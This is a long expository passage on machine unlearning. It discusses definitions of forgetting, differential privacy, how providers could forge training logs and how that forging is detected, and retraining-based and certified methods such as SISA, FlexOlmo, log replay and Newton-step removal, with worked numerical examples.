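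Nobody can measure the two distributions directly for a large model, since that would take many retraining runs. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions based on retraining "generally not auditable" for this reason. It proposes a check for statistical independence that needs only the model's outputs, and proves that passing this check, combined with a limit on lost performance, implies approximate agreement with retraining.

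### Differential privacy

The inequality comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can affect a trained model. A training algorithm is differentially private if adding or removing any one example changes the probability of every outcome by no more than ε and δ allow. The algorithm must meet this condition for all examples in advance, whether or not anyone asks for deletion. Unlearning, by contrast, lets an example have a large effect on the original model, as long as the procedure can later remove that effect.

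The ordinary mean is not differentially private, because the fourth person's value of 114 moves it from 42 to 60. A private version might count every value above 50 as 50 and then add random noise to the result. The fourth person would then move the mean only from 42 to 44, and the noise could hide that shift. The cap and the noise make the model less accurate, even if nobody ever requests deletion.

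A provider that trains with differential privacy at ε = 0.1 can meet the unlearning definition for a single request without changing the model. The guarantee weakens as requests accumulate, and for fifty people together ε could be as high as 5. A certified procedure has to give its guarantee for the whole forget set at once. Shrishak suggests that a provider using differential privacy could delete the records as requests arrive, then retire the model and train a new private one after enough requests.

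Researchers disagree about whether a provider that used private training can satisfy a deletion request by doing nothing. Shrishak thinks unlearning is still necessary, because each person's contribution is small but not zero. Bogen and colleagues report that some researchers consider private training sufficient. Shrishak's objection seems to count against certified unlearning too, since with ε above zero it may also leave a small contribution behind. For a single request, the two approaches can give exactly the same bound on what an observer could learn. A regulator could still accept only certified unlearning, but it would have to base that decision on something besides the resulting model, such as whether the provider acted on the request.

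*Forget Unlearning* shows that even perfect retraining can fail to protect a deleted record if people decide whether to request deletion after seeing the model. Suppose the person whose value is 40 requests deletion whenever the published mean is above 50, and does so on seeing the 60. The person whose value is 114 then asks too, and the provider retrains on 42 and 44, which gives 43. Without the 114, the mean would have been 42 from the start and nobody would have requested deletion. Someone who knows the other values and the first person's habits can therefore infer from the 43 that the data once included a large value. *Forget Unlearning* concludes that protecting deleted records requires protecting the records still in the database, and proposes an algorithm that adds noise during training.

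### Forged training records

These definitions describe procedures, but a person who requests deletion sees at most a finished model. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a provider cannot prove from the finished model alone that it left an example out of training.

The argument is that each training step depends only on the average gradient of its batch, so two batches with the same average gradient have the same effect. Suppose the one-number model is trained on a larger group of people, and one step moves it halfway towards 77, the average of 40 and 114. If the group also includes people with values of 76 and 78, a batch of those two would have moved the model to the same number.

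Suppose the provider keeps a training log that lists the batch and resulting weights at every step. The provider can replace 40 and 114 in the log with 76 and 78 and claim that it never used the 114. Anyone who recalculates that step will get the weights in the log. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

If a provider can forge every step that used an example, then its unchanged model is also a possible result of training without that example. The provider therefore already satisfies any definition of forgetting that requires only that retraining could have produced the model's weights. Forging also undermines training logs as evidence of real retraining. Researchers first proposed such logs so that developers could prove they owned a model if someone stole it. A thief would need to invent the model's whole training history, whereas a provider faking a deletion already has the true history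 and needs to change only a few entries.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the algorithm. On this view, a provider can claim at most that it ran a particular procedure, and it must let outsiders check that it did.

The argument defeats definitions based only on the final weights. It is weaker against the exact and (ε, δ) definitions, which already describe a procedure. Thudi and colleagues point out that a provider could also reproduce the probabilities by drawing each substitute batch as often as the original came up. But someone would have to work out that sampling rule from the old dataset, and ordinary retraining on the retain set would not follow it. Their point about evidence still holds for every definition, because a certified procedure produces one model, and one model can't show how probable it was, just as one throw of a die can't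 show that the die is fair.

### Whether forging works in practice

In experiments, Thudi and colleagues produced approximate forgeries. The substitute batches had almost the same effect as the originals, and the provider would have to pass off the difference as rounding error. Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues responded in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) with a test that can prove an exact forgery impossible at a given step. In a thesis, Baluta argues that a verifier has no reason to accept anything less than an exact match, because training is deterministic once the provider has fixed the random choices, software and hardware.

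The test works on numbers with a fixed count of binary digits. One batch can replace another without changing the weights only if a certain set of gradients, some added and some subtracted, sum to exactly zero. When whole numbers sum to zero, an even number of them must be odd. The test therefore uses only the last binary digit of each gradient, and applies standard linear algebra to check whether any selection of examples has an even number of odd gradients for every weight. If none does, the data contain no substitute batch.

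Baluta tried the test on 55 checkpoints (saved states of a model during training) from three image classifiers with about 60,000 to 5.7 million weights. The test ruled out exact forgery in every case. Baluta also found that if training continued from an approximate forgery, the weights eventually moved well away from those of the original run.

The test assumes that the provider picks its substitutes from a dataset it has already disclosed, so it does not cover a provider that invents suitable data. It examines one training step at a time, so it cannot rule out a completely different training history that leads to the same final weights. It applies only to models with more weights than training examples. It also fails on exact duplicates, because two identical records have identical gradients and can always be swapped. Web text contains many such duplicates.

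Suliman and colleagues agree that existing forgeries are detectable but consider it unrealistic to demand an exact match, since a verifier often won't have the original hardware. They compared the errors that forging leaves with ordinary rounding differences. When a forger replaced an entire batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times larger than rounding differences in two of the number formats they tried, and about 100 times larger in a third, the low-precision format bfloat16. A verifier who knows the normal size of rounding differences would catch these forgeries easily.

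A forger does much better when replacing only one example, as in a typical deletion request. With bfloat16 and batches of 100, the errors were sometimes no larger than rounding differences. Forging is easiest when the model already predicts the example well, because such an example barely moves the weights. But the example appears in every pass through the data, including early passes when its effect is large, and the forger needs a convincing substitute for each of those steps.

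The verifier also has to choose a tolerance. Allowing only the 10⁻⁸ difference measured on a single processor would mean rejecting genuine logs from another type of processor, where the difference can reach 10⁻⁶, but a looser tolerance makes forgery easier. Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding an exact forgery made of valid training data is computationally infeasible even for simple models, but they have not proved it. More recently, *The Measure of Deception* (2025) derived bounds on the data that could serve as substitutes, and *zkUnlearner* (2025) added defences against known forging methods to a cryptographic proof system.

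A provider would probably struggle to fool a verifier who has the full log, the training data and suitable hardware. The person who asked for deletion usually has none of these. Neither reply to Thudi and colleagues shows that the finished model alone is sufficient evidence that the example was removed.

### An example, a fact and a person

Duplicates are a problem for the definition of forgetting as well as for the forging test. If a dataset contains two identical records and the provider removes one, retraining may change the model very little. The provider has still met the definition, which applies to the removed record and not to the information in it.

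Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It resembles a model retrained without unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because the licensed pictures include people's own photographs of the character.

The same thing can happen with personal data. For example, a local newspaper might report that a teacher, Anna Berg, had treatment for alcoholism, and two blogs and a forum might repeat the story. Even if the provider exactly unlearns the newspaper article, the model may still describe the treatment because it also learned about it from the blogs.

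Removing the fact would mean finding every passage that states or implies it. The definitions don't explain how to do this search, because they start from a finished list of examples. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* notes that a fact or concept is often not explicitly represented in either the dataset or the model. A search that is too narrow will miss paraphrases, while one that is too broad may remove harmless text about the school or alcoholism.

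Removing everything about Anna Berg is an even larger task, and its boundaries are less clear. It might include the school's website, a former pupil's memoir and a colleague's holiday photos. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete someone's pictures should cover family photos, or photos with the person only in the background. The task is easier in some systems, such as the facial recognition models Shrishak describes, which treat each person as a separate category. The provider can try to make such a model stop recognising a given person. This changes how the model responds to the category but does not remove the influence of the individual photos.

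An output filter could instead block any answer about Anna Berg's health, but it doesn't change the weights, so it meets none of the definitions of unlearning. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* therefore doesn't count filters as unlearning. Bogen and colleagues observe that people now use "unlearning" for both removing training data and suppressing outputs, and warn that confusing the two leads to false expectations about legal compliance.

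Neither method fully prevents inference. A user might tell the model Anna Berg's age, job and address, and the model might guess her health from what it learned about similar people. Under the European Data Protection Board's draft test, such a guess probably does not relate to her if it would be just as good without her records. According to Bogen and colleagues, California's privacy regulators treat inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone.

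What the provider should remove therefore depends on the complaint. If Anna Berg objects that the provider had no right to train on a particular document, removing that document's influence addresses the objection, and Bogen and colleagues suggest that output filtering may then be irrelevant. If she objects that strangers can learn about her treatment, removing one of four documents may achieve almost nothing. Bogen and colleagues compare filtering with a 2019 EU Court of Justice ruling that required Google to remove links from search results in the EU but not necessarily to delete the underlying data.

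Retrained models also have limited value as evidence in copyright disputes. A developer might train a model without a songwriter's work, show that it still produces similar lyrics, and argue that the work was not the cause. Bogen and colleagues reject this argument because other copies or adaptations of the song may remain in the data. They are also wary of the opposite argument, in which the songwriter shows that the lyrics disappear after retraining, because two models trained on identical data can give different answers. Training several models with the song and several without it would reduce the second problem, at considerable cost, but would not address any remaining copies.

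## Retraining all or part of the model

A model retrained from scratch on the retain set meets every definition of forgetting that uses a retrained model as its standard. The provider discards the old weights, so nobody has to prove anything about how the deleted record affected them. The difficulties are practical and depend on what the provider has kept, how much the training costs, and how long the person who requested deletion has to wait.

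### Full retraining

The provider needs its training data and a record of where each item came from, known as provenance. Shrishak treats provenance as a prerequisite for all the other methods too, since a provider must know which rows concern a person before it can leave them out. The original training code matters less, because a provider that has lost it can use newer code and still remove the deleted record's influence, although the new model may differ from the old one in other ways.

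Developers often fine-tune a new model partly on an older model's answers, which are easy to overlook when retraining. If the older model learned from the forget set, its answers may carry some of that data's influence into the new model, so the provider has to replace them as well.

Shrishak says retraining works well for small models. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained a mid-sized language model, with 7 billion weights, on 1 trillion tokens. This took three days on 512 H100 graphics processors, or about 37,000 processor-hours. The compute needed for training grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a model with 700 billion weights, all of them active, and 15 trillion tokens would need about 1,500 times as much, or 55 million processor-hours. On 50,000 such processors, that would take more than six weeks, before any fine-tuning. A provider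 that started retraining on the day a request arrived would still miss the GDPR's one-month deadline.

*Unlearning in LLMs*, a 2026 survey, calls even partial retraining prohibitively expensive for models with billions of weights. That is surely right for a single request, but one retraining run can handle many requests. If the provider of the 7-billion-weight model collected 10,000 requests and retrained once, the run would take less than four processor-hours per request. Many providers also train new models regularly for commercial reasons, and leaving some records out of those runs adds almost no expense.

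CNIL accepts periodic retraining, but the main drawback is delay. On a quarterly schedule, a request waits about six weeks on average before training begins, and the old model stays in service until the new one is ready.

### Training in shards

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a method called SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated") to speed up retraining. The provider randomly divides the training data into equal parts called shards, so that each example is in only one. It trains a separate model on each shard, and the models exchange no information. To answer a query, the provider runs all the models and combines their predictions, for example by majority vote.

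The provider further divides each shard into slices. It trains on the first slice and saves a checkpoint, then continues on the first and second slices together and saves another, and so on until the model has seen the whole shard. When someone asks for deletion, the provider finds the example's shard and slice, returns to the last checkpoint from before that slice, and resumes training without the example. It must also delete the shard's later checkpoints, which still reflect the example.

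With the four values from earlier, one shard might hold 40 and 42 and the other 44 and 114. The two models store 41 and 79, and their average is 60. Deleting the 114 changes the second model to 44 and doesn't affect the first, so the average becomes 42.5. A single model trained on the three remaining values would store 42. The deletion is still exact, because the reference is a sharded system trained without the 114, which also gives 42.5. A provider that adopts SISA uses a different training algorithm from the start, and its accuracy may differ from that of a single model trained on all the data.

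The step that combines the predictions must not learn from the training data, or it would need unlearning too. Bourtoule and colleagues considered training a controller to decide which model to trust on each input. It improved accuracy only modestly, so they decided against adding another component that deletion requests could affect.

### What sharding saves

With 20 equal shards, one request requires retraining one model on a twentieth of the data, which takes about 5% of the compute of full retraining. Slices reduce this a little further. Suppose a shard has four slices and the provider spends the same number of passes on each stage. The stages then take 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of compute. A request takes 10 units if the example is in the first slice, 9 in the second, 7 in the third and 4 in the fourth. The average is 7.5, a quarter less than retraining the whole shard. Adding more slices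 brings the average reduction closer to one third but never beyond it, because nearly every request repeats the later stages, which use the most data.

Sharding avoids less of the retraining when the provider handles several requests at once. Each random request has a 0.95 probability of leaving a given shard unaffected, so the probability that twenty requests all leave it unaffected is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. On average, 7.2 of the 20 shards are unaffected and the provider has to retrain the other 12.8.

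| Random requests in one batch | Shards to retrain, of 20 | Share of full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |

If the provider handles twenty requests one by one, each taking 5% of the computation of a full retraining, the total equals one full retraining. SISA is therefore a good way to answer a few people quickly, but it is much less useful to a provider willing to let requests accumulate.

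One person's deletion request can also require retraining as many shards as requests from many people. If a person's biography appears 16 times in the data and the provider assigns the copies to the 20 shards at random, deleting them all means retraining about 11 shards. The provider can avoid this by putting all of a person's records in one shard, provided it can recognise them beforehand.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA on image and shopping data with 20 shards of 50 slices each. They measured the work of retraining by the number of examples the provider has to process again, after checking that training time grows in proportion to that number. In the table, the column for sharding alone comes from the same formula as the table above. For the ImageNet accuracy loss, an answer counts as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses.

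| Dataset | Requests | Reported speed-up | Speed-up from sharding alone | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63× | 3.0× | under 2 points |
| SVHN (photos of house numbers) | 18 | 2.45× | 1.7× | under 2 points |
| ImageNet (photos in 1,000 categories) | 39 | 1.36× | 1.2× | 19.45 points |

Most of the difference in SISA's time savings comes from the number of deletion requests, not the difficulty of the task. About 0.003% of each dataset was deleted, so ImageNet, the largest, had the most requests. With only four requests on a smaller version of ImageNet, the speed-up was 8.01×.

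The accuracy loss, however, depends on the task. ImageNet has about 1,280 photos per category, so a model trained on one of 20 shards is trained on only about 64 photos per category. Averaging the models' confidence scores instead of counting votes recovered about 4 points of the loss on average. Even on the easier datasets, using more than 20 shards lowered accuracy by over 5 points.

The method stops being useful when a batch contains more than about three requests per shard. Bourtoule and colleagues think this is acceptable, because research by Google on the right to be forgotten suggests about one request per million records. At that rate, a dataset of a billion web pages would receive a thousand requests. The provider would need more than 330 shards to gain anything from handling them together, and probably couldn't accept the resulting loss of accuracy. *SoK* (2026), a review of unlearning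 research, adds that more shards also mean more models to train and maintain. Each query has to pass through all of them.

A provider that can predict who will ask for deletion can group those people in a few small shards. In a simulation with three countries whose residents made requests at different rates, this reduced retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that the grouping could make predictions less fair, because people whom a model treats badly may be especially likely to withdraw their data.

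SISA's guarantee also assumes that deletion requests don't depend on the models' outputs. But people might ask for deletion when they notice that a model has memorised them, and whether it has may depend on which other records share their shard. The remaining records are then no longer split at random, whereas they would be if the provider had started without the deleted ones. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves guarantees that cover such requests, for a variant that draws each shard independently of the others.

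### Decision trees and recommenders

Sharding works with any kind of model, but slicing needs one that can continue learning from a checkpoint. Decision trees permit a different shortcut, but they can't use slicing because, as Bourtoule and colleagues point out, the program has to rebuild the tree when new data arrive.

A decision tree sorts cases using a series of questions. The first question in a lender's tree might be whether an applicant earns more than 30,000 euros, because that question best separated past borrowers who repaid from those who didn't. If the program stores the counts behind each choice of question, it can subtract a deleted borrower from the counts along that borrower's path and check whether each question is still the best one. Usually it is, and the tree keeps its shape. If not, the program rebuilds only the part below the affected question. Shrishak describes a 2021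 method by Brophy and Lowd that stores such statistics. The method also picks some questions near the top at random, so that deletions are less likely to change the questions on which the rest of the tree depends.

Deletion is easier still in nearest-neighbour recommenders, which keep a table of what each customer bought and suggest items that similar customers chose. To delete a customer, the provider removes their row and updates the lists of neighbours in which they appeared. Most customers have bought only a few of the items on sale, so there is little to update. Shrishak considers such systems well suited to exact deletion but gives no timings.

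In both cases the program keeps records or counts from which it can subtract one person's data, as with the mean. Nothing of the deleted record remains because, unlike most large neural networks, these models don't start from a previously trained model.

### Adapters on a shared base

Bourtoule and colleagues reduced SISA's accuracy loss by starting every shard's model from the same base model. They fine-tuned copies of an image model trained on ImageNet, one on each of ten shards of CIFAR-100, a smaller set of photos. The loss fell to about 4 percentage points, or less than 1 when a prediction counted as correct if the right label was among the model's top five. But every photo used to train the base model influences all ten copies, and retraining them on their shards can't remove that influence.

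The same limitation applies to adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a developer trains on top of a frozen language model. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) introduces S³T, a version of SISA in which the provider can delete data by switching adapters off. The top layer's adapter is trained on slice 1 only, the next layer's on slices 1 and 2, the one below that on slices 1 to 3, and so on. If someone's record is in slice 3, the provider switches off the third adapter and all those below it. The first two can stay in use without retraining because they were not trained on slice 3.

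A deletion from slice 1 would disable everything, so the provider trains several copies with the slices in different orders. With four slices, the orders might be 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. After a deletion from slice 1, the last copy still has working adapters for slices 2, 3 and 4. If another deletion then comes from slice 2, the third copy still has working adapters for slices 3 and 4. The provider has to retrain only when no shard has a usable copy left.

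In tests with Llama models of 7 to 13 billion weights, training the adapters in this way gave about the same scores as ordinary fine-tuning. On a small image dataset, SISA took 2.8 times as long as S³T to handle 1,000 deletion requests, and full retraining took 25 times as long. The comparison with full retraining favors S³T because it assumes that the model would otherwise be retrained after every request. S³T also loses accuracy between retrainings, because each switch-off discards what the model learned from everyone else's data in the slice.

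Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume that deletion requests for S³T concern only the fine-tuning data. If a hospital fine-tunes a public model on patient letters, S³T can remove a letter's influence exactly. But the model may still retain information about the patient's illness if the patient also wrote about it on a forum that the base model's developer scraped.

### Modules that can be taken out

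FlexOlmo applies the idea to whole datasets. It is a mixture of experts, a language model in which each layer contains several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each token. Developers normally train all the experts together. Shi and colleagues instead trained one model on public web text, froze it, and let each data owner train an additional expert alongside it. The owner changes only that expert's weights and the row of numbers that the router uses to select it, so no other part of the model learns from the owner's data.

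To withdraw a dataset, the provider removes its expert and the matching row in the router, which takes no training. In the full model, which has 37 billion weights and seven experts besides the public one, removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news and had little effect on other tasks. The team trained all the experts on data they held, to simulate seven separate owners.

This design lowers quality, but not by much. A smaller version of FlexOlmo with four experts averaged 47.8 across a set of benchmarks. An ordinary mixture of experts with unrestricted access to the data averaged 46.3 when trained with the same amount of computation, and 51.5 when trained on the same amount of data, which took twice the computation.

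Optional tuning of the router weakens the guarantee. Each owner can select public documents that resemble its private data, and the developer tunes the router on all the selections together. The router's rows for the other experts may then partly reflect a dataset that its owner later withdraws, at least through the choice of documents. For exact removal, a provider would have to repeat the tuning without that owner's selection or skip it altogether. Skipping it lowers the full model's average score only from 52.4 to 51.3.

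Removing an expert withdraws a whole dataset, which is suitable when a publisher's licence has expired. If one journalist asks for the deletion of one article, the provider has to retrain the news expert without it. Each expert learned from 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of the number used for the public model, so retraining one takes much less compute than starting again, but still a substantial amount.

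The public model also stays in place, with everything it learned. Shi and colleagues used a classifier to keep news out of the public data, but it could easily miss a blog that quotes an article at length. They also tested how often a model would complete documents from the mathematics dataset almost word for word, given the first 32 tokens and ten attempts. FlexOlmo reproduced 0.7% of 10,000 documents with the mathematics expert in place. The public model alone reproduced 0.1%, although it had never trained on that dataset. Shi and colleagues suggest that the openings of those documents largely determine what follows. Removing the expert can't be expected to lower the rate below 0.1%.

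FlexOlmo's clean separation depends on freezing the shared layers, but freezing them seems to work less well in the later stages of training, when a model learns to follow instructions and use tools. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) trained a tool-use expert with those layers frozen. It scored 20.3 on tool use, compared with 19.6 for the model without that training. When they unfroze some of the shared parts, the expert scored 46.4.

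Their system, BAR, therefore lets experts change the shared layers in some stages, then averages the different versions and trains the router on examples from every domain. They built it to reduce the compute that upgrades need and don't discuss deletion. Removing an expert from BAR would leave its contribution in the averaged layers. Exact removal looks possible if the provider has kept each expert's version of those layers, because it could then average the remaining versions and retrain the router, which takes only 5% of the fine-tuning data. But BAR also mixes general examples into every expert's training, and deleting one of those would affect all the experts that used it.

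### Replaying a logged training run

Sharding and modules require an unusual model, but replay keeps ordinary training and records it in enough detail to run it again. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) logs which examples each batch contained and in what order, along with the random seed, the learning rate and the step number. The provider also saves checkpoints. To delete an example, it returns to the last checkpoint saved before the example was first used and repeats the rest of the run, replacing the example with a blank that has no effect.

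Suppose the log for the model that moves halfway towards each value in turn lists 114, 40, 42 and 44. Subtracting the 114's step from the final result gave a useless answer earlier because the later steps had started from the wrong number. Replay repeats those steps starting from 0, the model's value before the 114. The model moves to 20, then 31, then 37.5, as it would have if it had never been trained on the 114.

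Abdullah X tested this on three language models. The largest, from the Pythia family, has 2,775,208,960 weights. After a random 5% of the training examples were deleted, every weight in the replayed model matched the result of a separate run without those examples. The log took up about 4 megabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for one checkpoint.

The weights match those from a run that leaves the deleted examples' places in their batches empty. A provider that regrouped the remaining examples into full batches would get different weights from the same data. Abdullah X says a provider should name the run it is using as a reference before calling a deletion exact, but doesn't claim that either run is the correct one.

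Replay saves little computation. Removing one example from a random position in a single-pass run means repeating half the run on average. To remove several examples, the provider must replay from the earliest one. Twenty random examples divide the run into 21 parts of equal average length, and the provider must repeat all but the first, or about 95% of the run. SISA with 20 shards would repeat 64%. In the Pythia test, the replay took 3,136 seconds and the original run took 3,183. If training makes several passes, every example appears in the first pass, so removing even one means repeating most of the run. With five passes, the average is about 90%.

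Replay is most useful for recent data. A provider that adds a new batch of customer conversations at the end of training could remove one by repeating only that last part of training. It would also have to discard any later checkpoints that reflect the conversation and protect the log, which still lists the identifiers of deleted records.

These experiments all used a single graphics processor and fixed software. Large models train on thousands of processors at once, which makes the order of additions much harder to control. The experiments also began from published models, so replay could remove only what a model had learned in the added training, not in the original pretraining. Abdullah X does not claim that the method satisfies Article 17, and notes that it generally can't help with a model whose training nobody logged. Shards and removable modules have the same drawback, because the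 provider has to choose them before training begins.

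## Weight updates with a mathematical guarantee

A certified method starts from the finished weights, whereas sharding and replay repeat part of the training. It moves the weights towards those that retraining would have produced, then adds random noise to hide the remaining error, which has a proven limit. The provider can therefore state an ε and a δ for the result. For small models with a simple structure, this is fast and the guarantees are strong. Guarantees for neural networks also exist, but so far they greatly reduce accuracy or depend on assumptions that don't hold for deployed models.

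### One Newton step

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, developed the best-known method for linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. Training such a model means finding the weights with the lowest loss, a measure of total error on the training data. At the lowest point the gradient of the loss is zero. Deleting an example changes the loss, so the gradient at the old weights is no longer zero. Its size, and the rate at which it changes, indicate roughly how far away the new lowest point is. Jumping there directly is called a Newton step:

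w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

Here w* is the trained weights and w⁻ is the weights after removal. Δ is the gradient of the deleted example's loss at w*, including the example's share of any penalty on large weights. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the retain set at w*, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.

Suppose a provider fits the line y = wx to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 4) by least squares, which minimises half the sum of the squared errors. The best w is 9/6 = 1.5. Someone then asks the provider to delete (1, 4). For the two remaining points, the gradient at w = 1.5 is 1 × (1.5 − 1) + 2 × (3 − 2) = 2.5, and the second derivative is 1² + 2² = 5. The step is −2.5/5 = −0.5, which takes w to 1. Retraining would give exactly the same answer, since both remaining points lie on the line y = x. The formula uses the deleted point's gradient, 1 × (1.5 − 4) = −2.5, which is the negative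 of the remaining points' gradient because the two sum to zero at the original optimum.

The provider needs H as well as the deleted point. If the original data had been (1, −1) and (1, 4), the trained w would also have been 1.5, but the correct w after deleting (1, 4) would be −1. The model and the deleted point are the same in both cases, so they are not enough to determine the correct update. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove limits of this kind for several standard learning algorithms. They conclude that a model designed for deletion without access to the other data may have to retain more information about its training set than an ordinarily trained model does. This is awkward for a provider that deletes its training data to comply with data protection law.

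The Newton step is exact for least squares because the second derivative is 5 whatever the value of w. For most other losses, the second derivative changes with w. Take a logistic model with a single weight, which predicts that people answer "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). If two people said yes and two said no, training sets w to 0, a probability of one half. If one who said no asks for deletion, retraining on the other three gives a probability of two thirds, so w is about 0.693. The Newton step reaches only 0.667 because it uses the second derivative at the starting weight. With ten people, five on each side, the error from deleting one "no" falls from 0.026 to 0.0009.

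### Hiding the remaining error

Guo and colleagues measure the error by the gradient that remains after the step, which would be zero at the true optimum. They prove that after one removal it is at most

4γC² / (λ²(n − 1))

where n is the number of training examples, C is the largest gradient that a single example can have, γ limits how fast the second derivative can change, and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. For least squares γ is zero, so no error remains. For other losses, more data or a stronger penalty makes the error smaller. In tests on handwritten digits, a bound calculated from the actual data was several orders of magnitude lower than this worst case, and the true error was much lower still.

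Even a tiny error in the updated weights can reveal that a deleted record was in the training data. Suppose only one person in the data lives in a certain village, and the model has a separate weight for that village. If the model were retrained without that person, the weight would be exactly zero. If removal leaves it at 0.001, anyone who sees the weights can tell that someone from the village was in the data.

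Guo and colleagues therefore add a random term to the loss before training, the sum of each weight times its own random number. This shifts the optimum by an unpredictable amount. After a removal, the model is slightly off the optimum for the random numbers the provider drew, but exactly at the optimum for slightly different ones. If both sets of numbers were about equally likely, an observer who doesn't know them can't tell an imperfect removal from a perfect retraining. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the random numbers need a standard deviation of about 4.4 times the bound on the remaining gradient, and halving ε doubles that. Since the noise is added before training, the provider has to plan for deletions in advance.

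The errors add up over successive removals, so the provider keeps a running total of the error bounds and retrains when the total exceeds what the noise can hide. In a test on a million photographs of ten kinds of scene, with ε = 1, the provider could make over 10,000 removals before retraining. Each removal took about half a second, while retraining took about two minutes. The method lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. A provider that can retrain in two minutes may prefer to do that, unless requests arrive constantly.

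The model in this test was only a linear classifier on top of a large network that other researchers had trained on a billion Instagram photographs. The guarantee doesn't cover those photographs, just as removing an adapter doesn't remove anything from the base model. Guo and colleagues also tried training the lower network with differential privacy, which covers its training data too. At an ε of about 0.1, this approach reached 71.2% accuracy on photos of house numbers, compared with 22.7% when they trained the whole network with differential privacy.

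Removing some people's records uses up more of the error budget than removing others. Among the handwritten digits, removing oddly shaped ones required the largest changes to the weights, and removing typical ones required the smallest. This fits the earlier finding that models memorise rare examples more. It also means that requests from the people with the most reason to want deletion may make the next retraining necessary sooner.

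The main obstacle to using Newton steps on larger models is the Hessian, which has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with a million weights it would have a trillion entries, or 4 terabytes at four bytes each, and the provider would have to invert it.

### Gradient steps and deletion capacity

*Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) avoids using the Hessian. The provider continues ordinary gradient descent from the current weights, using only the retain set, and adds noise to the weights before publishing them. In the least-squares example, a step size of 0.1 halves the distance to the new optimum with each step, so w moves from 1.5 to 1.25, 1.125 and 1.0625. After ten steps the remaining error is about 0.0005, and the noise needed to hide it shrinks at the same rate. This reliable progress requires a "strongly convex" loss, shaped like a single bowl that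 curves upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount.

The provider can keep a private copy of the weights without the added noise and start from it when handling the next request. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) explains that the guarantee then covers only the published weights. A stricter version, which Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi call perfect unlearning, also covers everything the algorithm stores internally, but it takes more steps per request. Under the weaker guarantee, the private copy still contains a small trace of each deleted record, which could matter to a regulator with access to the provider's servers.

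Accuracy also limits how many deletions a certified method can handle. In 2021 Sekhari, Acharya, Kamath and Suresh defined "deletion capacity" as the largest number of examples a provider can remove, at a given ε and δ, while the model's expected error on new data stays within a chosen margin of the best possible. A claim about certified removal is hard to interpret without such a number, because the (ε, δ) guarantee doesn't cover accuracy.

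According to *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024), the number of deletions that one variant of the Newton step is guaranteed to handle falls in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of weights. For the same dataset, a model with 10,000 times as many weights can therefore handle only a tenth as many deletions. Capacity also falls with model size when providers train with differential privacy and then do nothing when deletion requests arrive. Huang and Canonne proved matching upper and lower limits for this case in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023). The 2024 paper shows that capacity need not depend on model size when the deleted examples resemble the rest of the data, but this result still assumes a loss with a single optimum.

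### Requests made after seeing the model

Like SISA's guarantee, these proofs usually assume that deletion requests don't depend on the published model. *Forget Unlearning* describes a realistic case where this fails, in which security researchers demonstrate a privacy attack against a minority group and members of that group then ask for deletion.

The method of Guo and colleagues draws random numbers before training and keeps them in the model through all later removals. If these numbers happen to make the model treat certain people badly, and those people ask to have their data removed for that reason, their requests reveal something about the numbers. The numbers then hide the remaining error less well than the proof assumes.

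*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* shows that some methods' guarantees fail when people choose their deletion requests in response to published models. It describes sequences of such requests that leave the provider with models clearly different from retrained ones, even though the same methods are exact when the list of requests is fixed in advance. The paper proposes using differential privacy to protect the algorithm's internal random choices. If the published models reveal almost nothing about those choices, people's requests can't depend on them much. In experiments, less noise than the theorems require was enough to defeat the particular sequences tested, though other sequences might still succeed.

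### Guarantees for neural networks

The loss of a neural network has many low points, so two training runs that differ by one example can end with very different weights. Further training brings the weights together in the least-squares example, where the loss has a single low point, but it doesn't necessarily do so for a neural network. A certified method for neural networks needs some other way to limit the distance between the weights, or enough noise to mask it.

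*Langevin Unlearning* (Chien, Wang et al., 2024) adds noise at every step of both training and unlearning, and keeps the weights within a distance R of zero. After enough steps, the probability of each final model depends only on the dataset, not on the starting weights. Continuing to train on the retain set therefore brings the model steadily closer to a retrained one, as measured by ε. The proof covers networks with smooth activation functions, but the guaranteed progress per step can be extremely small because the bound contains a factor of roughly exp(4R²/v), where v is the variance of the noise at each step. With R = 1 and v = 0.01, this factor is e⁴⁰⁰, a number with 174 digits.

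Chien and colleagues call the bound too loose for practical use and tested the method only on logistic regression. It removed one example in a single step. Removing 100 examples at ε = 1 took at most about 2,500 steps, compared with 10,000 for retraining. The resulting models were about as accurate as retrained ones.

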